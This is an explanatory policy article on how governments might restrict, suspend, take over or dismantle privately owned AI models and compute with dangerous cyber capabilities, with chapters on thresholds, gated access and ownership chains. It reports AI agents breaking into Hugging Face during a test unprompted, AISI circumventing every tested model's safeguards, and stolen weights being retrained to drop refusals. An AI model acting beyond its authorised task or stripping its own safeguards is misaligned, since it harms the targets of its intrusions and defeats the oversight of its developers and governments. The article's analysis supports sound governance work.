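# State control over privately owned AI compute and autonomous agents with dangerous capabilities

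## What private capabilities are at issue, and what removing them means

State control over private AI is the set of legal and technical means by which a government can limit, stop, take over or destroy an AI capability that a company or person owns. It has become a practical question because a few private firms own the most capable AI models and much of the hardware that runs them, and some of those models can now break into computer networks without a person directing each step. Governments have long experience of disarming private armies and grounding unsafe aircraft. An AI model is more unusual than either because it is part machinery and part computer file, and the part a government can guard is often different from the part that does the harm.

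### The parts and how they depend on one another

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI. Analysts usually measure a mixed collection of chips in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100, an accelerator announced in 2022. A compute cluster links many accelerators so that they can work on one job. Training a model on a cluster produces model weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough accelerators can run the model.

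Running a trained model (inference) takes far less hardware than training it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on more than 16,000 H100 GPUs, but a compressed version runs on a single server with eight. A government that shuts down a huge cluster may therefore prevent the next model from being trained while the current one keeps running on a few racks elsewhere.

Most leading developers keep their weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, a developer that releases weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, because copies run on private machines that nobody oversees (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

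An autonomous agent is a model connected to tools and accounts (such as a command line, or a browser and an email login) that carries out many steps without a person approving each one. It depends on the model's weights and the compute that runs them, so cutting off inference stops the agent. But closing the agent's accounts leaves the weights untouched, and the weights survive the loss of any cluster as long as one copy exists elsewhere.

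### Coercive potential

Coercive potential is a tool's capacity to force others to comply, through damage or the threat of it, whatever its owner intends. The definition disregards intent because a tool can cause serious harm that its owner doesn't want. When OpenAI prepared to release its model GPT-6 Astra, it planned for malicious users directing the model and for the model taking harmful actions that nobody requested. OpenAI's agents had done the latter in July 2026, when they broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test. Theft of the weights could also lead to such harm. An owner's good character may be a reason for the state to act gently, but it doesn't show that the capability is missing.

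The definition most easily fits a model that can carry out network attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity in the company's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and execute a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

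OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind the announcement. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, a goal and up to 64 subagents, then only supervised for safety. After 29 hours, Astra had a chain of exploits that ran commands outside the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Irregular, a security firm that OpenAI engaged as an outside tester, reports more mixed results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra succeeded on 63% of Irregular's easy challenges against real software and hardware, up from 14% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. The two sets of tests used different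 targets and set-ups, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that targets described as "hardened" vary widely in how well they are defended.

AISI's tests allow a comparison across developers. In "The Last Ones", its simulated company network of about 20 machines, an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version finished in six of ten attempts and also solved a second simulation, built around industrial control systems, in three of ten. However, these networks had no active defenders, and the model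 started with access. AISI said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

So AISI built a harder test, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI's researchers had spent five months on the network, and its chief executive said they had expected it to hold for much longer.

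Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists some real limitations of the result. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from the start, a standard Windows protection for stored passwords was off, and no human team was watching for intruders. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization. He also said, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. The second remark probably matters more for judging coercive potential, because an extortionist can choose victims who are easy to hurt.

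AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. That is another reason to discount the results when judging what an ordinary customer could do, since Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into harmful cyber work. But OpenAI can turn its own safeguards off, so a state that wants to know what capabilities the company holds, or what a thief might steal, should look at the model without them.

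Evidence from actual attacks is more limited. In late 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that an "AI-enabled" attack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Some of its services were still offline a week later, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* adds that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These reports show the kind of damage at stake but provide little evidence about autonomy, because "AI-enabled" could mean that an agent did everything or that a criminal used a chatbot to draft emails.

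Coercion requires a threat of damage, not just damage itself. Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the power to hurt is bargaining power, and that it works best while the threatener holds the damage in reserve. The scenarios OpenAI used in planning Astra's safeguards would all work as such threats: a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance with multibillion-dollar consequences.

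A large cluster cannot attack anyone without model weights, but with Astra's weights loaded it multiplies the number of attacks an operator can carry out. The median Zero Energy run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security, so a thousand such runs would cost about $168,000, which a criminal gang could easily afford. The size of the cluster determines how many runs can go on at once, and therefore whether an attacker works through a country's hospitals over a year or reaches them all in the same week. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the official British forecast, similarly rates AI as unlikely to change what hostile actors want and highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

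An ordinary cloud data center is hard to classify. It may store medical records and run payrolls, mostly on general-purpose processors that are poorly suited to large AI models. Yet its owner could do great damage by cutting customers off, and could threaten to. Read literally, the definition covers such a data center, along with every power company and most banks. But the cloud owner's leverage works through customers who depend on the service, and governments already have contract law, competition law and continuity rules for dealing with it. A model that can break into networks can affect people who have never dealt with its owner. The data center gains this kind of power only when someone installs accelerators and loads a capable model, after which the building may look much the same from the street.

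This second kind of coercive potential comes from the combination of model weights, accelerators and access to the outside world, so a state can reduce it by acting on any of the three.

### Four degrees of removal

Removal means any state act that ends or limits a private holder's use of a capability. It has four degrees, which differ mainly in what remains afterward.

| Degree | What the state does | What the owner still has |
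|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Bars certain users, uses or places | The weights, the hardware and the permitted part of the business |
| Suspension | Stops use for a period or until the owner meets a condition | All the assets, but no use of them and no income from them |
| Transfer | Moves control to itself or to a holder it approves | Any payment due, the know-how, and perhaps a copy of the weights |
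| Dismantling | Deletes the weights, or disables or scraps the hardware | The know-how, and whatever staff, data and money could rebuild it |

These measures are ordered only roughly from mild to severe. For example, a permanent ban on serving foreign customers is a restriction, but it could cost a company far more than a two-week suspension.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 illustrates the two milder degrees, restriction and suspension, although a company's voluntary decision is not a removal. It reserved Astra's most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, which is what a restriction would look like from outside. It also halted certain training after the Hugging Face incident. On 28 August it restarted a large training run that it had paused, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI still had the chips, the staff and the unfinished model. When a government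 orders a suspension, the owner keeps these too and can resume as soon as the order lifts. One such order took two models offline in June 2026 under US export controls.

Transfer and dismantling are harder with AI than with older weapons because a model's weights are a file that can be copied. A navy that takes over a ship deprives the former owner of it, but a government that obtains a copy of a model's weights gains the capability without removing it from the company, unless the company also loses its own copies. Deletion is complete only when the last copy is gone, which is hard to prove. Accelerators, by contrast, are physical objects that inspectors can count and crush, though the owner may be able to buy more.

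### Why states claim the power

The usual starting point is the sociologist Max Weber, who in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation* defined the state as the human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Weber allowed that others may use force as far as the state permits it, which is why private security guards and arms manufacturers can exist. His definition therefore supports a power to license dangerous capabilities and revoke the licence, but it doesn't require a state to confiscate everything that could hurt someone. One could object that Weber was writing about physical force, whereas a network attack consists of data. That objection seems good for the theft of a customer list, but much weaker for an attack that stops a power station.

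The monopoly is fairly recent, even in Weber's sense. Janice Thomson's *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994) traces how European rulers hired and licensed private violence abroad for centuries before they suppressed it. A privateer, for example, was a private warship whose owner held a letter of marque, a government licence to capture enemy merchant ships and profit from their sale. Rulers liked the arrangement because it was cheap and they could disown it. Thomson argues that they gave it up when they found they couldn't control it. Privateers turned to piracy when wars ended, private adventurers dragged their governments into quarrels, and other states began to hold each government responsible for violence from its territory. The main European powers abolished privateering in the Declaration of Paris of 1856. The United States, which had a small navy and valued its privateers, refused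 to sign.

The East India Company, a British trading company that ruled much of India, commanded more than 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. After the rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred the Company's territories and army to the Crown through the Government of India Act 1858. Many of the Company's European soldiers objected to being transferred without their consent, and thousands took their discharge instead. A government that took over an AI company might likewise lose some of the company's engineers.

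The pressure between states that Thomson describes already has a counterpart in AI. CBS News reported that Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, said in a December 2026 speech that "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere".

The old cases are a poor guide to what the public would lose if a state removed a dangerous AI model. A shipowner could take the guns off a privateer and go back to carrying cargo. The East India Company had given up commerce in the 1830s, so few customers depended on its regiments for anything but order. Astra is, in OpenAI's words, the most capable model it has "ever broadly deployed", and the company sells access to it through ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users. The dangerous skill is also useful to them. After Astra had broken the browser and an operating system, OpenAI asked it to write up the flaws and draft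 the patches. *When AI leaves the lab* describes how the British government is itself exploring the use of frontier models to defend its departments. A state that switched off such a model for everyone could therefore weaken its own defences.

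## Separating the dangerous part from the useful part

The same skill can serve attackers and defenders, so a state that wants to remove the danger and keep the benefit needs a criterion for deciding which models, clusters and uses to act against. Any criterion will catch some harmless things and miss some dangerous ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what should worry a government and what it can measure. The main candidate criteria are training compute, money, measured capability and purpose of use, ordered roughly from the easiest to measure to the closest to the harm.

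### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has extra duties to test the model, secure it and report incidents. 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days.

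*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, makes the case for this measure. Compute correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type, and it is relatively easy to define and verify. Training at this scale is also so expensive that the threshold exempts small developers.

In practice, developers measure their own training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared three jurisdictions, including the EU and the US, and found that all of them relied on self-reported figures with no independent technical check. It is also debatable which computation should count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a developer should include the computation that produced synthetic training data, or count a stretch of training twice if it fails and is rerun from an earlier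 point. If models start to learn continuously while in use, it will be unclear where training ends.

A threshold based on training compute doesn't account for what happens after training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did better the longer it worked on a question, and the much smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the threshold regimes it reviewed attached any duty to inference, even though inference determines how many attacks an operator can run at once. Specialized models can also fall below the threshold. ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU threshold.

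The threshold also covers some models that nobody considers a hacking risk. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute used to train major models, lists the video generators Sora and Veo 2 as probably above 10^25 FLOP.

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a training threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold stay harmless. A developer could break the first condition by spreading its training over many small clusters. Nobody knows exactly how high the threshold can be before the second condition fails, which may be why experts disagree so widely about where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements, which would ban training above levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

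### A line of 10^25 applied to three models

The table applies the EU figure to real models using Epoch's data. Its last column gives the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | 126 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, April 2026) | No estimate | Very probably | 158 |
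| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, January 2026; open-weight) | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | 148 |

The threshold covers GPT-4, which is obsolete, but misses Kimi K2.5, which scores 22 points higher on the ECI and used little more than a quarter of GPT-4's training compute. Epoch likens an 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.5 is also the only one of the three models that anyone can download, so it would be the hardest for a state to recall. The comparison shows that compute can rank models' general ability in the wrong order once developers learn to train more efficiently. It doesn't show that Kimi K2.5 is dangerous, because the ECI doesn't measure skill at attacking networks.

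To establish how much compute was used to train GPT-5.5, a regulator would need OpenAI's own records. When developers disclose too little, Epoch sometimes estimates training compute from benchmark scores, but when it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the estimate is right at the 10^25 threshold, the true figure could easily be 5 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as o1, because their scores also depend on how long they work on each answer.

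The number of models above such a line also grows with time. GPT-4 was the first above 10^25. By mid-2025, Epoch had identified 33 and could not rule out another 22. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also draws on Epoch's data but gives only about 18 for May 2026. It places GPT-4.5 above 10^26, whereas Epoch's mid-2025 list puts that model at 6.4 × 10^25. The number of models ever trained above a fixed line can't fall, so the two counts probably differ in which uncertain estimates they include.

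Raising the threshold to 10^26 would help only briefly. Epoch projects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update its threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. A higher threshold would also leave more models like Kimi K2.5 below it.

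Any line between dangerous and useful capabilities goes out of date as open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On cyber skills, the gap was 6–7 months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Even if the general lag is eight months, a state that removes a closed model has less than a year before something similar is available to download.

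The EU reduces these errors by treating the 10^25 threshold as a presumption of systemic risk. A company above the threshold can argue from its model's capabilities that the model poses no such risk, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it could do so for ESM3. Officials can therefore use compute to choose which models to examine first, while basing their decisions on capability.

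### Money spent or earned

Auditors already check what companies spend and earn, so a financial criterion needs no new science. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a rule covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into broadly capable AI. They argue that companies' finances change more slowly than their models, so legislators would have to revise the figure less often. California's frontier AI law combines a compute threshold with a revenue test. Testing any single model would also miss dangers that belong to the company as a whole, such as a poorly guarded but powerful training secret, or hundreds of small models run together.

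The criterion would wrongly flag a rich company with harmless models. It also misses developers who achieve a lot with little money. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that rivalled o1, reportedly cost $6 million to train, although CSIS notes that the full cost, including the work leading up to it, seems to have been much higher. The criterion could also miss a thief who copies a model's weights, because the thief may have no research budget.

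Money is also an awkward basis for removal because it identifies a company but not the dangerous thing the company owns. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulators to use their threshold to choose which firms to watch and learn from, and it seems well suited to that. It would not help a state decide what to switch off, because it does not distinguish a firm's exploit-finding model from its translation software.

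### Measured capability

A government can instead test for the skill it fears. An executive order in the Federal Register (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", with the help of classified cyber tests. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this puts an intelligence agency in charge rather than a civilian body. The order's scheme for early government access to models is voluntary. The White House finalized the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Secrecy may stop developers from tuning their models to the tests, but it also makes it hard for companies to predict whether their models will be covered and for outsiders to check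 the decision.

Capability is a more direct indicator of harm than compute or money, but capability tests still can't separate attack from defence. They also miss skills that nobody thought to look for and skills that appear only when a model has enough time. For example, if AISI had stopped its Zero Energy runs after an hour, it would probably have recorded a failure for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if discovering a dangerous skill brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look for it. Government testers can reduce that problem if they get access to the model early enough. Even then, dangerous skills may emerge in the middle of training, when they are hardest to measure.

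The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, notes that the AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. It wants Congress to have a federal body maintain a capability-based definition too, and update it as the technology changes. A threshold that rises with the most advanced models keeps the list of regulated models short. But a fixed standard seems better for removing dangerous capabilities, because a hospital's network is no safer against last year's model when a stronger one comes out.

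### Purpose of use

A purpose test is based on what someone does, or intends to do, with a model. The provider can observe requests, and a court can establish intent afterwards. In principle this is the most precise of the four criteria, because it can deny an extortionist access to a model while a drug company continues to rent the same one.

Requests from legitimate and malicious users can look identical. A tester hired by a bank to attack its network asks for much the same help as a criminal attacking that bank. Lists of regulated uses can also grow unreasonably long. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affects people's access to jobs, loans and other services. On their reading, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because an algorithm chooses who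 sees the advertisement.

Using purpose to distinguish dangerous uses from useful ones fails more seriously when no person intends harm, as in the Hugging Face break-in, or when no provider is monitoring the model's use, as with an open-weight model on a private machine.

### Removing part of a model

Developers already try to separate dangerous uses from useful ones inside a single model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5, the version for general customers, has stricter safeguards. OpenAI does something similar with GPT-6 Astra, whose public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Under this approach, called gated access, the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, runs separate classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and relaxes these controls for customers it has vetted. In effect, it restricts functions based on their capability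 and grants access to them based on the customer's purpose.

If gating works, it is the least disruptive form of removal, because the public loses only one function. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an opinion article, argues that Anthropic's earlier restricted release of Mythos set a precedent for releases designed around access control, monitoring and coordination with government. A state could turn such an arrangement into a legal restriction fairly easily, since the developer has already built the access controls.

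The evidence on how well gates work is mixed. In OpenAI's tests, Astra let through 8.5% of the trick requests. At that rate, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent, which real attempts aren't. Repeated attempts also give the developer a chance to spot the account and close it, though a patient attacker can open another. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that the expert effort needed had risen about fortyfold between two models released six months apart. So good safeguards can stop casual misuse and slow down experts, but a state shouldn't count on them to stop a well-funded team.

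The gate also exists only where the developer runs the model. A thief who copies the weights leaves the classifiers behind and can retrain the model until it stops refusing. According to CSIS, the US export order of June 2026 blocked foreigners from Fable as well as Mythos, so the government evidently didn't consider Anthropic's gate sufficient.

Gating a closed model also works only until open-weight models catch up. In October 2026, Epoch reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Gating may still be worthwhile, because a delay of several months gives defenders time to patch a lot of software.

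### How the Chemical Weapons Convention uses purpose

Chemicals posed the same problem long before AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but allows a huge, privately owned civil industry. Under its "general purpose criterion", a toxic chemical, or an ingredient for one, is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose such as medicine, farming or industry, and only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

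Chlorine shows why the drafters chose such a broad rule. Waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water, and it isn't on any of the treaty's lists. It became a chemical weapon when Syrian forces dropped it on towns. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's enforcement body, later attributed several of these attacks to Syria's air force.

Inspectors can't measure intentions, so the treaty also lists specific chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers substances with few peaceful uses, such as sarin, and limits each country to one tonne in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and which factories now use to make plastics. Companies report activities above set amounts, such as 30 tonnes of production a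 year for Schedule 3 chemicals, to their governments. The governments pass these declarations to the OPCW, whose inspectors visit plants to check them. A member state can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, but none ever has.

The schedules become outdated, just as compute thresholds do. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the schedules did not include it. Member states added Novichoks the following year, but the general purpose criterion had already made it illegal to use them as weapons.

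Inspectors can test what chemicals are for because their use leaves physical traces. Phosgene consumed in making plastics can't also be used in a weapon, and inspectors can compare how much a factory made with how much it used and shipped. Running a job doesn't use up an accelerator, so the same chip can run protein research in the morning and a network attack in the afternoon. The "types and quantities" of chips therefore reveal little about their owner's intentions. The closest equivalent to a chemical plant's stock records would be logs of the jobs a cluster has run, but these may contain customers' secrets, and a dishonest owner could falsify them.

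So purpose probably can't be the main test for general computing. It could still work for more specialized systems, such as a model that a company has specially trained to attack networks and stripped of its refusals, when the company has no security business to explain it. A purpose test could also serve as a legal backstop, as it does for chemicals, so that an attacker gains nothing by staying just under a numerical limit.

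The treaty uses measurable quantities to determine who must declare and the broader rule to determine what is forbidden, and this division may be its more useful lesson. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds researchers divided over compute thresholds and suggests exploring hybrids of compute and test results. For removal, a sensible version would use compute or spending to determine who must report and submit to testing, capability to determine what to restrict, and then purpose to determine which users keep access.

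### What civil users lose when the state gets it wrong

Two American incidents from 2024 suggest what could happen if a state leaves an attack tool in the wrong hands or abruptly withdraws widely used software, although neither involved a dangerous AI model or a government order. In February, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments, and 74% of hospitals in an American Hospital Association survey reported direct effects on patient care. In July, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

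How much harm withdrawing a model does depends mostly on how quickly its users can replace it. Someone who uses it to draft letters can switch to a competitor the same afternoon. A hospital that has validated the model on its own records would have to test a replacement before trusting it with patients. An electricity company that uses it to watch for intruders would lose part of its defences, possibly just when the government thinks an attack is likely. Shutting down a whole cluster is even less selective, because it also stops the work of tenants who never used the dangerous model.

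A state therefore has to compare full withdrawal with the next-best measure, rather than with doing nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaving a model alone would cause an expected $10 billion of harm, and that gating it would prevent 90% of that at negligible cost. Full withdrawal could then prevent at most another $1 billion. If withdrawal costs civil users $100 million a day, it stops being worthwhile after ten days. A short suspension while engineers repair a gate could easily be worthwhile even when a permanent ban is not. The calculation changes if the gate is weak or the possible harm is much greater, and officials may have to decide without a confident estimate of either.

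Advance notice would reduce the damage to hospitals, but it would also give an attacker time to finish the attack or copy the weights. Exempting essential services would require the state to know which services depend on the model, and a hospital may not know this itself if the model runs inside software it bought.

Users who have lost a model once will also take precautions. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government should hold the weights of the models it relies on so that a vendor can't withdraw them. Epoch's data don't fully support his claim that open-weight models have already caught up with the frontier, but his advice also makes sense for a hospital or a power company. The more often states switch off hosted models, the more reason such users have to keep an open-weight model on their own machines, where the state would find it much harder to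 switch off.

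## Who owns the parts, and whom a government can order

Running a hosted AI service usually involves several companies, so a government that wants to switch it off must decide which of them to order. The addressee (the person or firm named in a legal order) must be subject to that government's law and able to do what the order requires.

### The owners behind one service

Grok, the AI model and chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a useful example because a lawsuit has revealed unusual detail about its electricity supply. Musk's rocket company SpaceX owns xAI. The newest Grok cluster, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is part of a complex planned for about 860,000 Nvidia accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. Gas turbines about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, help power it (the distance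 is from IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI*). The table shows what each owner in such a chain can usually do, though individual contracts differ.

| Owner | In Grok's case | What it can switch off | What it usually can't see | What binds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Nvidia | New chips, repairs and software updates | What its chips compute after the sale | Sales contracts; export controls |
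| Cloud company | xAI itself | One customer's account, or every machine | The content of a customer's encrypted work | Customer contracts; data-access laws |
| Data center landlord | xAI's own group | Power, cooling and entry to the building | Which models run inside | The lease; planning and safety law |
| Power supplier | MZX Tech, an xAI subsidiary, for the turbines | Electricity to the whole site | Anything except how much power the site draws | Supply contracts; utility and pollution law |
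| Model developer | xAI | The model, for every customer it hosts | What customers do with copies on their own servers | AI laws; terms of service |
| Deploying organization | The Pentagon, among others | An agent's tools and accounts, and its own staff's access | How the developer trained the model | Its contract with the developer; the law of its own field |
| Shareholders | SpaceX, and through it Musk and public investors | Nothing directly, but a majority can replace the directors | Daily operations | Company law; foreign investment review |

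The developer can act most precisely, because it can withdraw one version of a model and leave the others running. A power supplier can only cut power to the whole building, but this may be harder to get around. A developer that loses one cloud account can try to rent from another company, whereas replacing a large power supply may take years. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, the 27 turbines listed in the lawsuit had a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, and an Oak Ridge report puts the wait for some large gas turbines at more than five years.

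A cloud company that cuts off a customer on suspicion alone may owe damages for breach of contract, but a valid government order usually excuses the breach. The company may therefore prefer a formal order to an informal request.

Grok is unusual because one corporate group owns most of the model and the infrastructure behind it. Utility Dive describes MZX Tech as xAI's subsidiary for energy infrastructure and real estate, so an order to the group could reach the model, the machines and the turbines together. Ownership is usually more divided. For example, a hospital might rent an agent from a software company that buys access to a model from a developer. The developer might rent chips from a cloud company that leases its data center from a landlord. Each of them can tell the government that the problem lies with one of the others.

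### Territory and nationality

International law recognizes two main grounds for giving these companies orders. The territorial principle lets a state regulate conduct that happens on its soil or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle lets it regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. If Microsoft runs a data center in Ireland, the Irish government may regulate the data center because it is on Irish soil, and the American government may regulate how Microsoft runs it because Microsoft is an American company.

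Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how far such claims could extend. They used an AI search tool to look for data center projects in 193 countries through news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and reviewed all the data by hand. The search, which ended in the third quarter of 2024, found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, none in the United States. They counted a company as a project's operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there. Most projects didn't disclose how many chips they had, so the researchers used reported investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

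US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment. Among projects that were reportedly for AI, their share of investment was 56%. Chinese companies operated 5% of the total, which is probably an underestimate because China discloses little. Local companies in other countries accounted for 11%, although many governments had promoted domestic data centers to gain independence from foreign powers.

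The researchers then estimated how much of the world's computing capacity the US could claim authority over. They added the 54% located inside the country to 48% of the remainder, which gives 76% (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). The same calculation for AI data centers gives 80%.

These figures could be wrong in either direction. The study found no operator for 36% of the investment. Where it did find one, US companies had about 75% of the investment, and if that share held everywhere, the 76% would rise to almost 89%. But the missing Chinese data centers probably have few American operators, so including them would lower the US share. The 54% figure counts hyperscale data centers, the very large sites of companies such as Amazon and Google, so it may not match the distribution of AI chips.

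Even an accurate figure would measure legal claims rather than control. Richardson and colleagues warn that several governments may claim the same data center, and that the outcome depends on each government's power to enforce its claim, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. The US and China already require their companies to hand over certain data wherever they store it. The US government would probably have to negotiate with host countries to restrict computing abroad in this way.

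In the 1960s, the US Treasury told the American manufacturer Fruehauf to stop its French subsidiary from supplying trailers bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors went to court, and in 1965 a Paris appeals court upheld the appointment of a temporary administrator to run the company and carry out the contract. A host government could try to have an administrator appointed for an American-run data center too, since the building and local staff are within its reach. But a cloud company's headquarters can often lock machines abroad before a local judge has heard the case, whereas Fruehauf couldn't disable its trailers remotely.

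A government can also act through the chip designer. Every AI project in the study whose chips the researchers could identify used American-designed GPUs. The US government can therefore restrict future chip supplies even to a data center with no American operator, but the chips already there will keep working.

### How the form of ownership matters

A state can most easily control a capability when a few large domestic firms own it. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, expanded its access to unreleased models by signing agreements with just three developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Companies of that size have known addresses and a lot of property to lose, so they can hardly ignore a court.

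When a founder controls the company, the state can't count on pressure from other investors. Mark Zuckerberg owns a minority of Meta's shares but holds a majority of the votes, so the other shareholders could not make him withdraw a model. A legal order would still bind Meta. The founder's attitude matters more when the state needs cooperation, because one person can give or withhold it on impulse. In June 2025, President Trump threatened to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts. Musk then announced that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft, which NASA relied on to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, but he backed down within hours.

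When many customers share a cluster, a government can order the cloud company to close one account without cutting off the others. But the account holder may be a reseller or a shell company, and the cloud company may not be able to tell who is using the chips. Richardson and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal that data center operators keep records for governments and verify what AI companies say about their use of compute. This would help identify a hidden customer, but not an agent that has no reachable owner.

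### Replacing a foreign owner: TikTok

If a foreign parent owns the business, a government may try to make the parent sell it. The main American body for this is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury. It reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks and can negotiate conditions with the buyer. The president can block a purchase or order the buyer to undo it.

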